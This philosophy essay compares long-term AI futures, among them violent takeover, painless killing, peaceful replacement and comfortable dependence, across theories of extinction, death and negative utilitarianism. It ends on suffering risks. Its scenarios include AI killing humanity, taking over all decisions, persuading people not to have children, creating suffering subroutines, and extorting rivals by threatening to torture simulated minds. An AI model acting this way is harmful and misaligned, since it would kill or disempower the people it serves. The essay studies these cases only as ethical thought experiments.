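# Do death and suffering capture what matters in long-term futures dominated by AI?

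## What does it mean to judge a future by its deaths and suffering?

The death-and-suffering measure is one of the simplest ways to judge whether one long-term future is worse than another. It counts how much suffering a future contains and how many people in it die early without having chosen to. Rival views also count other things, such as the happiness of people not yet born or the ability of humans to run their own affairs. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems could one day replace humans, or take over all their decisions, and might do either without hurting anyone.

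In one possible future, people live long and happy lives, freely decide to have no children, and leave the world to AI when the last of them dies of old age. In another, humanity continues indefinitely in comfort while AI makes every important decision. Nobody dies early or suffers in either future, so neither is bad when judged by deaths and suffering. Many people still think something has gone badly wrong in both, though it is hard to say what. Perhaps this measure leaves something out, or perhaps the reaction is a mistake and people would feel the same unease about any world very unlike their own.

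### Five futures

Those two futures belong to a set of five test cases. The starkest is the *violent takeover*, in which AI kills everyone and causes great suffering in the process. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) describes a version in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) kills everybody on Earth over a week, by means that nobody understands, and then harvests the atoms in their bodies. Torres, a philosopher, is sceptical that this will happen and asks only what would be bad about it.

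*Painless killing* has the same death toll without the suffering. AI kills everyone instantly and without warning, so nobody has time to be afraid or to grieve.

*Peaceful replacement* is the childless future just described. Torres considers a similar case, in which an AI persuades everyone that having children is wrong. The test case stipulates that the choice is free, because one might doubt this when a superintelligence has argued people into it. Like the two killings, peaceful replacement ends in AI succession, in which AI systems take over from humans as the main inhabitants or rulers of the future.

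In *comfortable dependence*, humans remain healthy and content while AI makes every important decision and produces most of the culture. Nobody has died as a result, but humanity is disempowered, meaning that it has lost effective influence over its own future.

Finally, in the *human-led future*, humans stay in charge and ordinary illness, grief and death continue. Even ordinary illness causes death and suffering on a large scale. Torres cites estimates of 10 million cancer deaths a year and 55 million people living with dementia.

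None of these descriptions specifies whether the AIs feel anything, and the verdicts may depend on it. If the machines that inherit the world enjoy their existence, peaceful replacement leads to a world full of good lives. If they feel nothing, nobody is there to benefit from what they do. If they suffer, the future is not free of suffering after all. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a defence of the view that effects on the far future matter most, hold that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for conscious software. That makes both happy and miserable machines possible, but it gives no reason to expect either from the particular machines that end up in charge.

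### The measure and its neighbours

A thing has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake, not for what it brings about. A banknote has no final value because it is valuable only for what it can buy. Someone who thinks the Great Sphinx would be worth keeping even if no one ever saw it again thinks it has final value.

*Welfare*, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives pleasure and friendship as examples of what might make a life good for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what else makes a life good in this way, including whether running one's own life does. *Welfarism* is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. If a forgotten painting burns and nobody's life goes better or worse as a result, a welfarist concludes that the world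 is no worse.

Welfarists still have to decide how to compare populations. On the *total view*, the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it. If n individuals ever live and wᵢ is the lifetime welfare of the i-th, the value of a future is w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ. So ten billion good lives are better than eight billion equally good ones, even if the extra two billion are digital minds. The enormous numbers in the literature come from adding up lives this way. In one of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, a civilisation of digital minds spreads across the Milky Way and lasts 10¹¹ centuries with 10³⁴ lives in each, or 10⁴⁵ lives in all. If humans stay on Earth and last as long as a typical mammal species, there are 10¹⁴ lives.

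*Person-affecting views* reject that way of adding. They hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, usually someone who would exist either way. On these views, a couple who decide not to have a child, even one who would have been happy, make nothing worse, because the decision is worse for nobody. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper describes the approach as one on which it matters to improve people's lives but not to create more good lives, and accepts that on such a view extinction "would not be so bad".

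The death-and-suffering measure holds that a future is bad only to the extent that it contains suffering and involuntary early death. It is narrower than most welfarist views, which count joy as well as pain. If nobody suffers or dies early against their will, the measure rates a world of mild contentment the same as a world of rapture or a world with nobody in it.

The measure counts only "involuntary" deaths, which excludes those that are freely chosen. It also counts only "early" deaths, but it doesn't supply a baseline for what is early. Death at ninety is not early by present standards, but it might be if medicine could keep people healthy for centuries. The choice of baseline affects any calculation in lives, such as the one in Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

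Adding up deaths over time also creates a problem. Suppose that only half of those 10 million annual cancer deaths count as early, and that medicine never improves. In about 1,600 years, cancer alone would cause eight billion early deaths in the human-led future, as many as the painless killing. A total over all of history would therefore favour the killing, which hardly anyone attracted to the measure wants to say. One way to avoid this conclusion, and roughly the one Torres takes, is to ask only what is bad about the killing itself, leaving aside any later deaths it prevents.

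### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

"Human extinction" can mean either the process by which humanity dies out or the condition that follows, in which there are no humans. Torres calls the first Going Extinct and the second Being Extinct, and models the distinction on the one philosophers make between an individual's dying and being dead. A person can dread the pain of dying without being troubled by the thought of being dead, or can dread both.

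Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad "at least insofar as" it would cause human suffering or involuntary premature death. The words "at least" allow for other reasons. *Equivalence views* hold that extinction is bad *only* because of the deaths and suffering involved in going extinct, so the state of Being Extinct adds nothing bad. Torres points out that, on these views, extinction poses no moral problem of its own, since we can describe everything bad about it in ordinary terms such as killing and pain.

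*Further-loss views* hold that humanity's no longer existing is a loss beyond the harm of dying out. In the best-known illustration, from 1984, Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much bigger than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only killing the last 1% also eliminates humanity's whole future. Torres illustrates the dispute with a graph that plots badness against the percentage of people who have died. On both views, the line rises as more people die. At 100%, it goes flat on equivalence views but jumps on further-loss views, by an amount that depends on how much value one thinks the future would have held.

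People in the further-loss camp disagree about what the lost future would have contained. Holders of the total view count the missing happy lives. Others point to unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, or to the disappearance of the only beings known to act for moral reasons. All of them would condemn an extinction that hurt nobody. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he thought that if everybody refused to have children it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He might have judged peaceful replacement by AIs less harshly if the AIs were happy, since a utilitarian of his kind has no obvious reason to care what happy beings are made of.

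People with *pro-extinctionist views* think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Some think life contains too much suffering to be worth continuing, and others are concerned for the rest of the biosphere. Most of them reject killing. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement's motto is "May we live long and die out", which would also fit peaceful replacement. There are exceptions, though. Torres mentions a group called the Gaia Liberation Front that favours wiping out humanity with designed pathogens.

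Murilo Vilaça, a Brazilian bioethicist, objects to this whole scheme. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) complains that Torres claims a consensus while citing very few references, having earlier called the same thing the "default view", and never explains why these three positions are the main ones. The first complaint is fair, because the word "consensus" suggests a survey of what philosophers think, and Torres offers none. The second is less convincing, because once the harms of dying out are counted, Being Extinct can make things worse, make things better or make no difference, and there is a position for each.

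Torres claims to be an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", and is also somewhat sympathetic to arguments from the other two camps. An equivalence theorist can still take AI risk seriously. The violent takeover would be an almost unimaginable horror, and knowing that the end was coming for everyone could add a despair that no smaller disaster brings. Peaceful replacement could also involve great suffering. The antinatalist David Benatar, who thinks it wrong to have children, expects that the last generation might live so badly that creating a few more people to ease the decline could be justified. The test case avoids this problem by stipulating that everyone is happy to the end, which a real attempt at peaceful replacement might not achieve.

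The scheme classifies views about extinction, but nobody goes extinct in comfortable dependence, so an equivalence theorist need not accept the death-and-suffering measure in that case. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has argued, within a theory based on which principles people could reasonably reject, that allowing extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive now. People have interests besides staying alive and avoiding pain, and these may well include having a say in their own future. Someone could therefore be indifferent to peaceful replacement and still object strongly to comfortable dependence.

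### Who counts as human?

So far "human" has meant a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Several of the most influential writers on extinction define it differently, which can reverse the verdict on an AI takeover.

In his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He later used the same phrase to define "humanity". Torres takes humanity to have gone extinct if instances of it existed at one time and none exist later. By these definitions, if a superintelligence built on Earth killed every *Homo sapiens* and survived, humanity would not be extinct, because the superintelligence is intelligent and originated on Earth. In a 2011 online discussion of a draft by Bostrom, under the heading *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important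 Task for Humanity*, one reader remarked that an unfriendly AI also fits the description, and another wondered whether it would really be "life".

Greaves and MacAskill define "human" more carefully, to include *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". Under this definition, humanity would continue through an AI descendant that matters morally about as much as a person does. It probably would not continue through one that feels nothing, if moral status depends on being able to feel. The definition comes from a footnote to an estimate of how many future lives there will be, where it makes sense to include everyone who matters. Neither definition makes the killing acceptable. Eight billion people would still be dead, and under Bostrom's definition the event could still be an existential catastrophe if the machines wasted the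 future.

Finneron-Burns takes the opposite view in *‘Humanity’*. She argues that writers on extinction tend to build what they value about humans into the definition of humanity, and she proposes defining it as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends if machines replace humans, even if the machines can do everything that humans can. It can also end while people are still alive. One of her examples is a population so dependent on technology that it has lost its intelligence, which is close to one possible outcome of comfortable dependence.

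Whether "human extinction" has occurred therefore depends on the definition as well as the facts:

| Meaning of "humanity" | All *Homo sapiens* dead, AIs have rich inner lives | All *Homo sapiens* dead, AIs feel nothing | Comfortable dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The species | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bostrom | No | No, if a machine counts as life | No |
| Greaves and MacAskill | No, if the AIs are descendants | Yes, if moral status requires feeling | No |
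| Finneron-Burns | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if people lose their powers of reason |

Finneron-Burns admits that her definition does not explain why human bodies should matter if machines can have the reason, culture and flourishing. Following Bernard Williams, she suggests that human bodies may not matter from the point of view of the universe but do matter to humans, who feel a kinship with other humans. A sceptic will say that this kinship explains the preference without justifying it.

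Torres, writing in Salon (2023), distinguishes three meanings of human extinction. Terminal extinction happens when the species dies out forever. Final extinction also requires that it leave no successors. In normative extinction, there are successors, but they lack some attribute that matters. For example, they might be machines without any inner life. With these terms, two people who both say they oppose human extinction can find out whether they agree. One may want to keep *Homo sapiens*, while the other would be glad to see something better replace it. Torres adds that some further-loss views amount to pro-extinctionism if "humanity" means only the species.

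The death-and-suffering measure avoids most of this trouble, since we can count deaths without first deciding whether humanity has survived them. We still have to decide whose suffering counts. Torres's consensus view mentions only *human* suffering, and an equivalence theorist who kept to that wording would find nothing bad in a peaceful replacement that ended with billions of machines in agony. The death-and-suffering measure isn't restricted to humans, so if the AIs can suffer, their suffering is included in the total.

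## Why would anyone count only death and suffering?

The death-and-suffering measure counts only things that almost everybody already thinks are bad. People who disagree about religion, art and space colonisation can still agree that it is bad when a child dies of leukaemia or someone spends months in pain. Anyone who wants the measure to include the survival of a species or a culture has to persuade people who don't care about it.

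This agreement doesn't show that only death and suffering matter. Most people who agree about leukaemia also think that love and knowledge are worth having, so anyone who counts only death and suffering needs a reason to exclude everything else.

One reason is impartiality. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, in any century and whatever their species, so a measure based on it is less likely to favour worlds that resemble our own. A monk from 1300 might look at the empty monasteries of modern Europe and conclude that everything important had gone, and people today might feel the same about a world whose songs and jokes all come from machines. Neither reaction is good evidence that the people living in those worlds are badly off. But joy is also good for whoever feels it, so impartiality gives no reason to leave it out.

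The measure also appeals to people who don't want hypothetical people to outweigh real ones. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another ten million years. If they all count, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million lives in expectation, more than the population of the European Union. Torres worries that reasoning like this could justify neglecting people who are poor and sick today. As an example, Torres cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument that, other things being equal, we should prefer to save lives in rich countries because people there are better placed to protect the long-term future. That conclusion is uncomfortable, but it is more a reason to doubt the total view than to adopt this measure.

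### A loss to nobody

The main argument for counting only death and suffering is that a loss has to be a loss to somebody. Torres gives this as one reason to hold an equivalence view, arguing that if no one is left to suffer from humanity's absence, the absence harms no one and is hard to see as bad.

Torres answers the objection that this view makes light of extinction by arguing that people underrate the deaths themselves, because the mind goes numb at large numbers. Torres suggests breaking these numbers into smaller ones, so that a million deaths becomes a hundred thousand deaths, ten times over. Covering everyone now alive would mean repeating the exercise for a million deaths about 8,000 times. Someone who did so might see no need to count the unborn to explain why extinction would be so bad.

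The classic version of the argument comes from Narveson's (1967) defense of utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*. Critics had complained that utilitarians must want as many children as possible, so long as each would be more happy than miserable. Narveson replied that the critics had misread the theory. Making everyone as happy as possible, he argued, means that *if* a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, so failing to add people doesn't violate the theory.

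Narveson illustrates the mistake with an imaginary country called Fervia. Its king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the country. The average does go up, but no Fervian is happier, and the citizens would rightly feel cheated. He thinks that anyone who says a happy baby increases the general happiness is using the same trick. The neighbours are as happy as before. The baby isn't happier *as a result of being born* either, because there was no earlier, less happy condition to compare with.

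The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart said he would prefer a universe of two million happy beings to a universe of one million equally happy ones, but wouldn't know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. Narveson's explanation is that population size is a matter of taste, not morality. He argues that a duty to keep promises doesn't require us to make as many promises as possible, and in the same way a duty to help people doesn't require us to create people to help. He even denies that a universe with people in it is, as such, morally better than one without. Decades later, Narveson said he had long since given up utilitarianism but still held that nobody receives life by being created, because no one exists beforehand to receive it.

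Narveson does allow that new people can matter because of their effects on others. A country needs a fairly large population to sustain industry, concert halls and art galleries, and he thinks there might be a duty to have children if people would suffer because their numbers were too low. Low numbers would normally be a serious problem for a population that was dying out, since somebody has to look after the old, but in peaceful replacement machines presumably do the work.

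Finneron-Burns thinks an extinction that hurt nobody would not be wrong. Her view comes from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) criticise her argument in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* and identify two restrictions it depends on: only individuals can object to a rule, and they can't object on behalf of impersonal values. For example, a person may reject a rule because it would hurt her, but not because it would leave the universe without cathedrals.

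Under these restrictions, Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She accepts only the last two. She rejects the end of civilisation because it is an impersonal loss. She also argues that the unborn have no objection to a rule that allows us not to create them, because if we follow it, they will never exist to bear any burden from it. She adds that existence is what someone needs in order to have interests, rather than an interest itself.

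She also argues that if every possible person could complain about not being created, even ordinary daily activities would be wrong. Almost anything we do affects who will exist later, so there would be a complaint against nearly every rule.

Finneron-Burns's list is very close to the death-and-suffering measure, but it gives reasons why causing extinction would be *wrong*, while the measure ranks futures as better or worse. Someone could agree with her that a generation does no wrong by having no children and still think the world it leaves behind is worse. Narveson dismisses that thought as a matter of taste, so his view supports the measure more than hers does.

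### Why death is bad

Anyone who uses the measure has to explain why a painless death is bad. Epicurus argued that being dead can't be bad for anyone, because good and bad depend on experience and the dead have no experiences. An Epicurean can object to the terror and pain of the violent takeover, but painless killing involves neither. If only suffering counts, it would even be better if AI painlessly killed everyone than if it painlessly killed 99% of people, because the 80 million survivors would grieve.

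Few people can believe Epicurus's claim that death doesn't harm the person who dies, and a defender of the death-and-suffering measure has to reject it, since the measure counts early deaths even when they don't hurt. But his reasoning is uncomfortably close to the argument about extinction. If humanity's absence is harmless because nobody is around to suffer from it, then a murdered man's absence should be harmless to him for the same reason. The defender therefore has to argue more carefully that what matters is whether there was ever someone who lost anything, even if nobody is left to notice the loss.

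Thomas Nagel's 1970 deprivation account fits that version well. On this account, death is bad for someone when it takes away a good life they would otherwise have had, even if they never experience the loss. Nagel points out that if a man's friends mock him behind his back, it seems a misfortune for him even if he never finds out. On his account, we measure how bad a death is by comparing the life that ended with the life that would have continued.

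The Roman poet Lucretius asked why we should mind the time after our deaths when nobody minds the time before birth. Nagel answers that a person who dies at 30 loses time they could have lived, but they could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been somebody else.

On Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account, how bad a death is also depends on how closely the victim is connected to the future they lose. A 30-year-old has plans for next year and will remember this year when it comes, while a newborn has no plans and will remember nothing. Both would have had good years ahead, but the newborn has a weaker interest in those years at the time of death.

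Suppose an AI painlessly kills a 30-year-old and a newborn who would each have lived happily to 80. On McMahan's account, the badness of each death is roughly the sum of *w* × *c* over the lost years, where *w* is how good a year would have been and *c*, from 0 to 1, is how strongly the victim was connected at death to the person who would have lived that year. The deprivation account is the special case in which *c* is always 1. Let *w* be 1 for every year, and let *c* average 0.8 for the adult and 0.1 for the newborn. These averages are invented, and only the large difference between them matters.

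| Account | The 30-year-old, with 50 good years ahead | The newborn, with 80 good years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Epicurean | 0 | 0 |
| Deprivation | 50 | 80 |
| Time-relative interest | 40 | 8 |
| Simple count of early deaths | 1 | 1 |

On the deprivation account, the baby's death is much the worse of the two. Some people accept this, but the same reasoning makes an early embryo's death worse still, if the embryo is already the individual who would have lived the years lost. McMahan's account avoids that result, but it implies that a newborn's death is only a small loss to the newborn. The parents' grief would usually make up much of the difference, but no parents would be left to grieve if AI killed everyone at once.

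None of these theories supports the simple count in the bottom row. Everyone's equal right not to be killed explains why the two killings are equally wrong, but it doesn't justify counting all deaths equally, because the measure is also supposed to cover deaths that violate nobody's rights, such as if an asteroid hit the same two people. A count of early deaths is probably best understood as a rough substitute for something else, such as lost years. Any calculation in life-years already assumes the deprivation account or something close to it.

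### Good years for people who never exist

If the 30-year-old's death is bad because she loses fifty years of friendship, work and pleasure, then those things matter. A child who is never conceived might have had eighty such years. The defender has to explain why those years count for nothing when the woman's fifty count for so much.

The obvious reply is that the woman's life went worse than it would have gone, whereas the child who is never conceived has no life to go worse. This is Narveson's argument again, and it is consistent with the deprivation account, which compares two possible lives of the same person.

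Beard and Kaczmarek think that asking whether a future is worse for anyone makes the wrong comparison. Borrowing from Derek Parfit's last paper, they argue that being alive can be *good for* someone without being *better for* them than never existing. A life is good for someone if they are glad to have it, but it can't be better for them than nonexistence, because nonexistence isn't a condition that anyone is in. Parfit proposed that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even when the people who would have benefited don't exist in it. By this principle, peaceful replacement by AI is in one way worse than a human-led future full of good lives, although it is worse for nobody.

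Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony. The reason seems to be how bad the life would be for the child, even though the child would otherwise never have existed. If a terrible life can give us a reason not to create someone, it is natural to ask why a wonderful life can't give us a reason to create someone.

Narveson answered that a duty to relieve suffering has the form "if someone is suffering, help them", so we can break it only if someone is suffering. Having the miserable child creates a sufferer, but not having the happy child leaves nobody whom we have failed to make happy. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, makes the related point that creating a miserable person is wrong because an actual person will be miserable, not because misery threatens a merely possible one.

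This explains how there could be a duty not to have miserable children but no duty to have happy ones. It is less helpful for comparing futures. If a couple do have a happy child, an actual person will be happy, and the logical form of duties doesn't stop us from calling that a better outcome. To deny that it is better, the defender has to return to the claim that an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody. The intuition about losses that harm nobody supports that claim, but the intuition about miserable children counts against at least its simple form.

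The defender can't easily compromise by giving possible people a little weight. If each counted for a thousandth as much as an existing person, Sagan's 500 trillion possible people would still count as much as 500 billion existing ones, more than sixty times the number now alive. The weight has to be zero, or extremely close to it, unless we stop adding claims together, as contractualists do. They compare objections one person at a time, and Beard and Kaczmarek say that a possible person's claim need not be as strong as an existing person's. A contractualist could therefore accept much of their argument and still permit peaceful replacement, because someone who doesn't want a child has a strong objection to any rule that would make her have one.

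Another defense is to explain why death is bad without mentioning good years. Bernard Williams held that some desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, give a person a reason to stay alive, and that death is bad because it frustrates them. The defender could add that a frustrated desire is bad while a satisfied one is merely not bad. The unborn lose nothing because they have no desires, and the defender doesn't need to count good years.

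This suits the measure well and makes sense of the exception for deaths that people choose. But a man of 30 might be so depressed that he has no wishes for the future, even though he would recover completely next month if he lived. If an AI killed him painlessly tonight, it would frustrate almost none of his wishes. Most people would think that he had lost fifty good years, and would be reluctant to deny that loss to save the theory.

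### Each generation adds to the total

Leaving out future happiness is a worse problem if the measure still counts future pain, as the running total of cancer deaths did. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die if humanity does *not* go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. If the measure counts all those deaths but none of the good years people live before them, every additional generation makes the future worse by that measure.

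Let T₀ be all the suffering and early death among people alive now, T₁ the same for the next generation, and so on. The total for the human-led future is T₀ + T₁ + T₂ + …. If AIs that feel nothing peacefully replace humans, the total is only T₀, assuming that people alive now fare equally well in both futures. Since every generation will include some suffering, the human-led future is always worse by this measure.

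On this measure, fast enough medical progress can make the human-led future better than painlessly killing everyone, but not better than peaceful replacement. Suppose the present generation suffers one billion early deaths in the human-led future, and each later generation suffers half as many as the one before. The deaths add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 billion, however long humanity lasts, which is fewer than the eight billion in the painless killing. But if a trillion people were to live in bliss after us, and exactly one of them died young in an accident, a planet of unfeeling machines would still score better.

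Narveson noticed a version of this problem. He argued that if we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, we would break it by having any child who was going to be less than perfectly happy, which we can foresee of almost everyone. He concluded that there is probably no such duty. But a strict duty to prevent suffering seems to have the same problem, since nearly every child will one day break a bone or lose a parent. Narveson avoided this problem in practice by talking only about children who would be miserable.

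A few people accept the conclusion that humanity should end. Negative utilitarians, who prioritize reducing suffering over increasing happiness, have long discussed it. But most people drawn to the death-and-suffering measure don't want that conclusion, so they need some way to keep future pain from adding up.

### Counting only the people who already exist

The simplest way to do this is to count only the deaths and suffering of people who already exist. T₁, T₂ and everything after them then don't count, so the human-led future and peaceful replacement are equal as long as people alive now do equally well in both. Painless killing is far worse than either because eight billion existing people lose the rest of their lives, and the violent takeover is worse still. This is close to what many people believe about extinction.

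If the last generation also has better health in peaceful replacement than it would have in the human-led future, peaceful replacement is still better, but because existing people are better off and no longer because their grandchildren are never born. The restriction also gives the defender a principled answer about good years, which is that both the good and the bad things in a life matter, but only for people who already exist.

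Restricting the measure to existing people also means that it excludes anything that happens after they die. Suppose a company releases an AI system that will do no harm for two hundred years and will then start torturing everyone it can find. The measure gives this torture no weight because none of the victims are alive today, which is alarming in a method for judging long-term futures.

One might widen the count a little to include anyone who will exist whatever we choose. If the AI makes their lives worse, we can object on their behalf. This objection works for next year's schoolchildren, but it stops working surprisingly soon because of what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Narveson describes the problem as one about cases in which a different decision would have led to different children being born.

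Suppose a government can hand the economy over to AI quickly or slowly. The quick policy makes everyone alive now richer, but leaves people in 2250 poorer, sicker and more likely to die young, though still glad to be alive. The two policies also put people in different jobs and cities, where they meet different partners and have children at different times. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person. After two centuries, perhaps nobody alive under the quick policy would have existed under the slow one. The sick people of 2250 can't complain that the quick policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. So if an outcome is worse only when it is worse for somebody, the quick policy has made nothing worse.

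Nagel pointed out, against Lucretius, that a person born at a very different time would be someone else. This fact helps to explain why a dead man has lost something, but it also makes it hard to say that the people of 2250 have lost anything.

Bennett's remark about actual misery suggests a middle course. We could count the misery of anyone who will really live, including people not yet conceived, but only if their lives are bad overall. The torturing AI would then count against a future, but a broken arm in an ordinary childhood would not, because the good parts of that life outweigh the bad. This view avoids concluding that a single rockfall could condemn a trillion happy lives, and it is probably the most attractive way to care about future suffering without accepting a duty to create happy people.

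This measure no longer counts only death and suffering, though, because happiness can now compensate for pain within a life. It still doesn't count the sick but contented people of 2250 as a problem. And among billions of people, some will almost certainly have lives that are not worth living. If those lives count against a future while nobody's happiness counts for it, peaceful replacement by unfeeling machines again ranks above the human-led future.

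For a long time Parfit responded by looking for reasons that don't belong to any particular victim. In a passage that Beard and Kaczmarek quote, he argues that since we can't appeal to the personal reasons of people who never exist, we should appeal to the impartial reasons of people who do. We can then say that the quick policy is worse because the people living in 2250 have worse lives than others would have had in their place. This is sensible, but it means an outcome can be worse even though it is worse for nobody. Anyone who accepts this can no longer reject further-loss views simply because humanity's absence harms no one.

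## What follows if only suffering counts?

Counting all suffering would bring people in the far future back into the total, including anyone an AI tortures two hundred years from now. If early death no longer counts separately, nobody needs to explain why a painless death is bad. But a painless death may then count as an improvement, because it prevents any pain the victim would have suffered later.

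Karl Popper gave the best-known modern statement of the idea in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wrote that people in pain make "a direct moral appeal" to the rest of us for help, but that a contented man has no comparable claim on us to make him happier. He wanted to replace the aim of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with that of the least avoidable suffering for all. In 1958 R. N. Smart, the brother of J. J. C. Smart, named this position *negative utilitarianism* and argued that it would require us to destroy the world.

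According to Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), Popper accepted that this would follow if minimising suffering were the test of right action, but replied that he had meant minimising suffering only as a rule of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022) disputes this account, since Popper also called the fight against suffering a duty. Both sides agree that he was not a utilitarian.

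### Rules for ranking futures

Let *H* be all the happiness in a future and *S* all the suffering. Suppose that we measure them by the trades people would make in their own lives, so that one unit of happiness just makes up for one unit of suffering. If welfare is happiness minus suffering, the total view ranks futures by *H* − *S*. Ord distinguishes four negative alternatives, which we can write as follows:

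- *Absolute*: the future with less *S* is better, and *H* is irrelevant.
- *Lexical*: the future with less *S* is better, and *H* only breaks ties, much as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters match.
- *Lexical threshold*: some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. If *E* is the suffering beyond that line, the future with less *E* is better, and *H* − *S* breaks ties.
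- *Weak*, or weighted: the future with the higher *H* − *kS* is better, where *k* is some number greater than 1.

The threshold rule probably has the widest appeal. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a critical post, explains this appeal by comparing extreme suffering to the loss of a loved one, which no amount of money could make up for.

Lukas Gloor's *tranquilism* uses a theory of happiness to reach something like the absolute rule. It holds that when thirst, boredom or tight shoes make us want the moment to be different, this craving is itself a kind of suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor 2017) explains that, on this view, pleasure is good only because it drives such cravings out of the mind. Someone in tranquil meditation, or absorbed in a video game, is therefore as well off as someone in ecstasy. An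 absolute negative utilitarian can admit that ecstasy is better for the person who has it and still give that no weight, whereas a tranquilist denies that it is better.

Teo Ajantaival calls views like this *minimalist axiologies* (an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others). Each ranks outcomes by how little they contain of some bad thing, such as suffering, craving or frustrated preferences, and treats nothing as good for its own sake. Knowledge and freedom can still matter a great deal on these views, but only because they help people prevent misery.

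### The five futures again

On the absolute rule, painless killing by machines that feel nothing is the best of the five futures, because suffering stops at once. Peaceful replacement by the same machines is slightly worse, because the present generation has time to suffer a little more. Even the violent takeover ranks above a human-led future that lasts for thousands of years, as it does on the running total of cancer deaths. Ord concludes that, on such a view, the best healthcare system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives.

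These verdicts assume that the machines also get rid of animals and never build anything that can suffer. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, points out that if only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, many of which starve or die young.

The differences between the rules are clearer if we compare three futures, starting from the moment of decision. In the first, unfeeling AI kills everyone painlessly. In the second, comfortable dependence lasts until another 300 billion people have lived, each with one unit of happiness and a thirtieth of a unit of mild pain. In the third, conscious AIs inherit the world. A trillion of them have one unit of happiness each, but another billion, about one in a thousand, live in torment, with 90 units of suffering each. The numbers are invented, and the table gives totals in billions of units.

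| | Painless killing | Comfortable dependence | Thriving AI civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, *H* | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Suffering, *S* | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Extreme suffering, *E* | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Total view, *H* − *S* | 3rd (0) | 2nd (290) | 1st (910) |
| Weighted view, *H* − 10*S* | 3rd (0) | 1st (200) | 2nd (100) |
| Lexical threshold view | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Lexical and absolute views | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

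The weighted ranking agrees with the total view if the weight is below 8.75. Above about 11, the AI civilisation ranks below no life at all, and above 30, comfortable dependence does too. Under any fixed weight that gives the AI civilisation a positive score, it would rank first if it were large enough. If it were ten times larger, with the same share of its members in torment, its weighted score would rise from 100 to 1,000 and it would come first.

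The lexical views would rank the AI civilisation below the painless killing, however large the civilisation was and even if only one of its minds were in torment.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Some researchers worry about futures resembling the case of one tormented mind in a thousand. Sotala and Gloor define a *suffering risk*, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those lived in torment, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

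Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, the population is so large that the terrible suffering of a fraction of it exceeds all of Earth's past suffering. In a net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber them across everyone who will ever live. Sotala and Gloor think a classical utilitarian might accept the first two in exchange for even more happiness, but never the third. That isn't quite right, because the third definition counts lives without weighing how happy or unhappy they are. If the happy minority were ecstatic and the majority only slightly miserable, *H* − *S* could still be positive.

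An AI could cause suffering like this without malice. Pain seems to have evolved because it is an efficient way to steer behaviour. A superintelligence that needed billions of worker programs might give them something like pain for the same reason, if software can suffer at all. Sotala and Gloor call such programs *suffering subroutines*. The AI might also have little reason to give them joy. On one psychological theory, positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's own skills and resources, and an AI that wants obedient workers may not want that. Even an AI that aimed to maximise happiness might use suffering subroutines, if painless designs took longer to develop and the delay meant fewer happy lives.

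*Mind crime* is the mistreatment of simulated beings. An AI might study human psychology by running simulations detailed enough to be conscious, then delete them. It could simulate the evolution of life on Earth to learn how common intelligent life is, repeating all the animal suffering along the way. It could also extort a rival that cares about suffering by creating minds and threatening to torture them.

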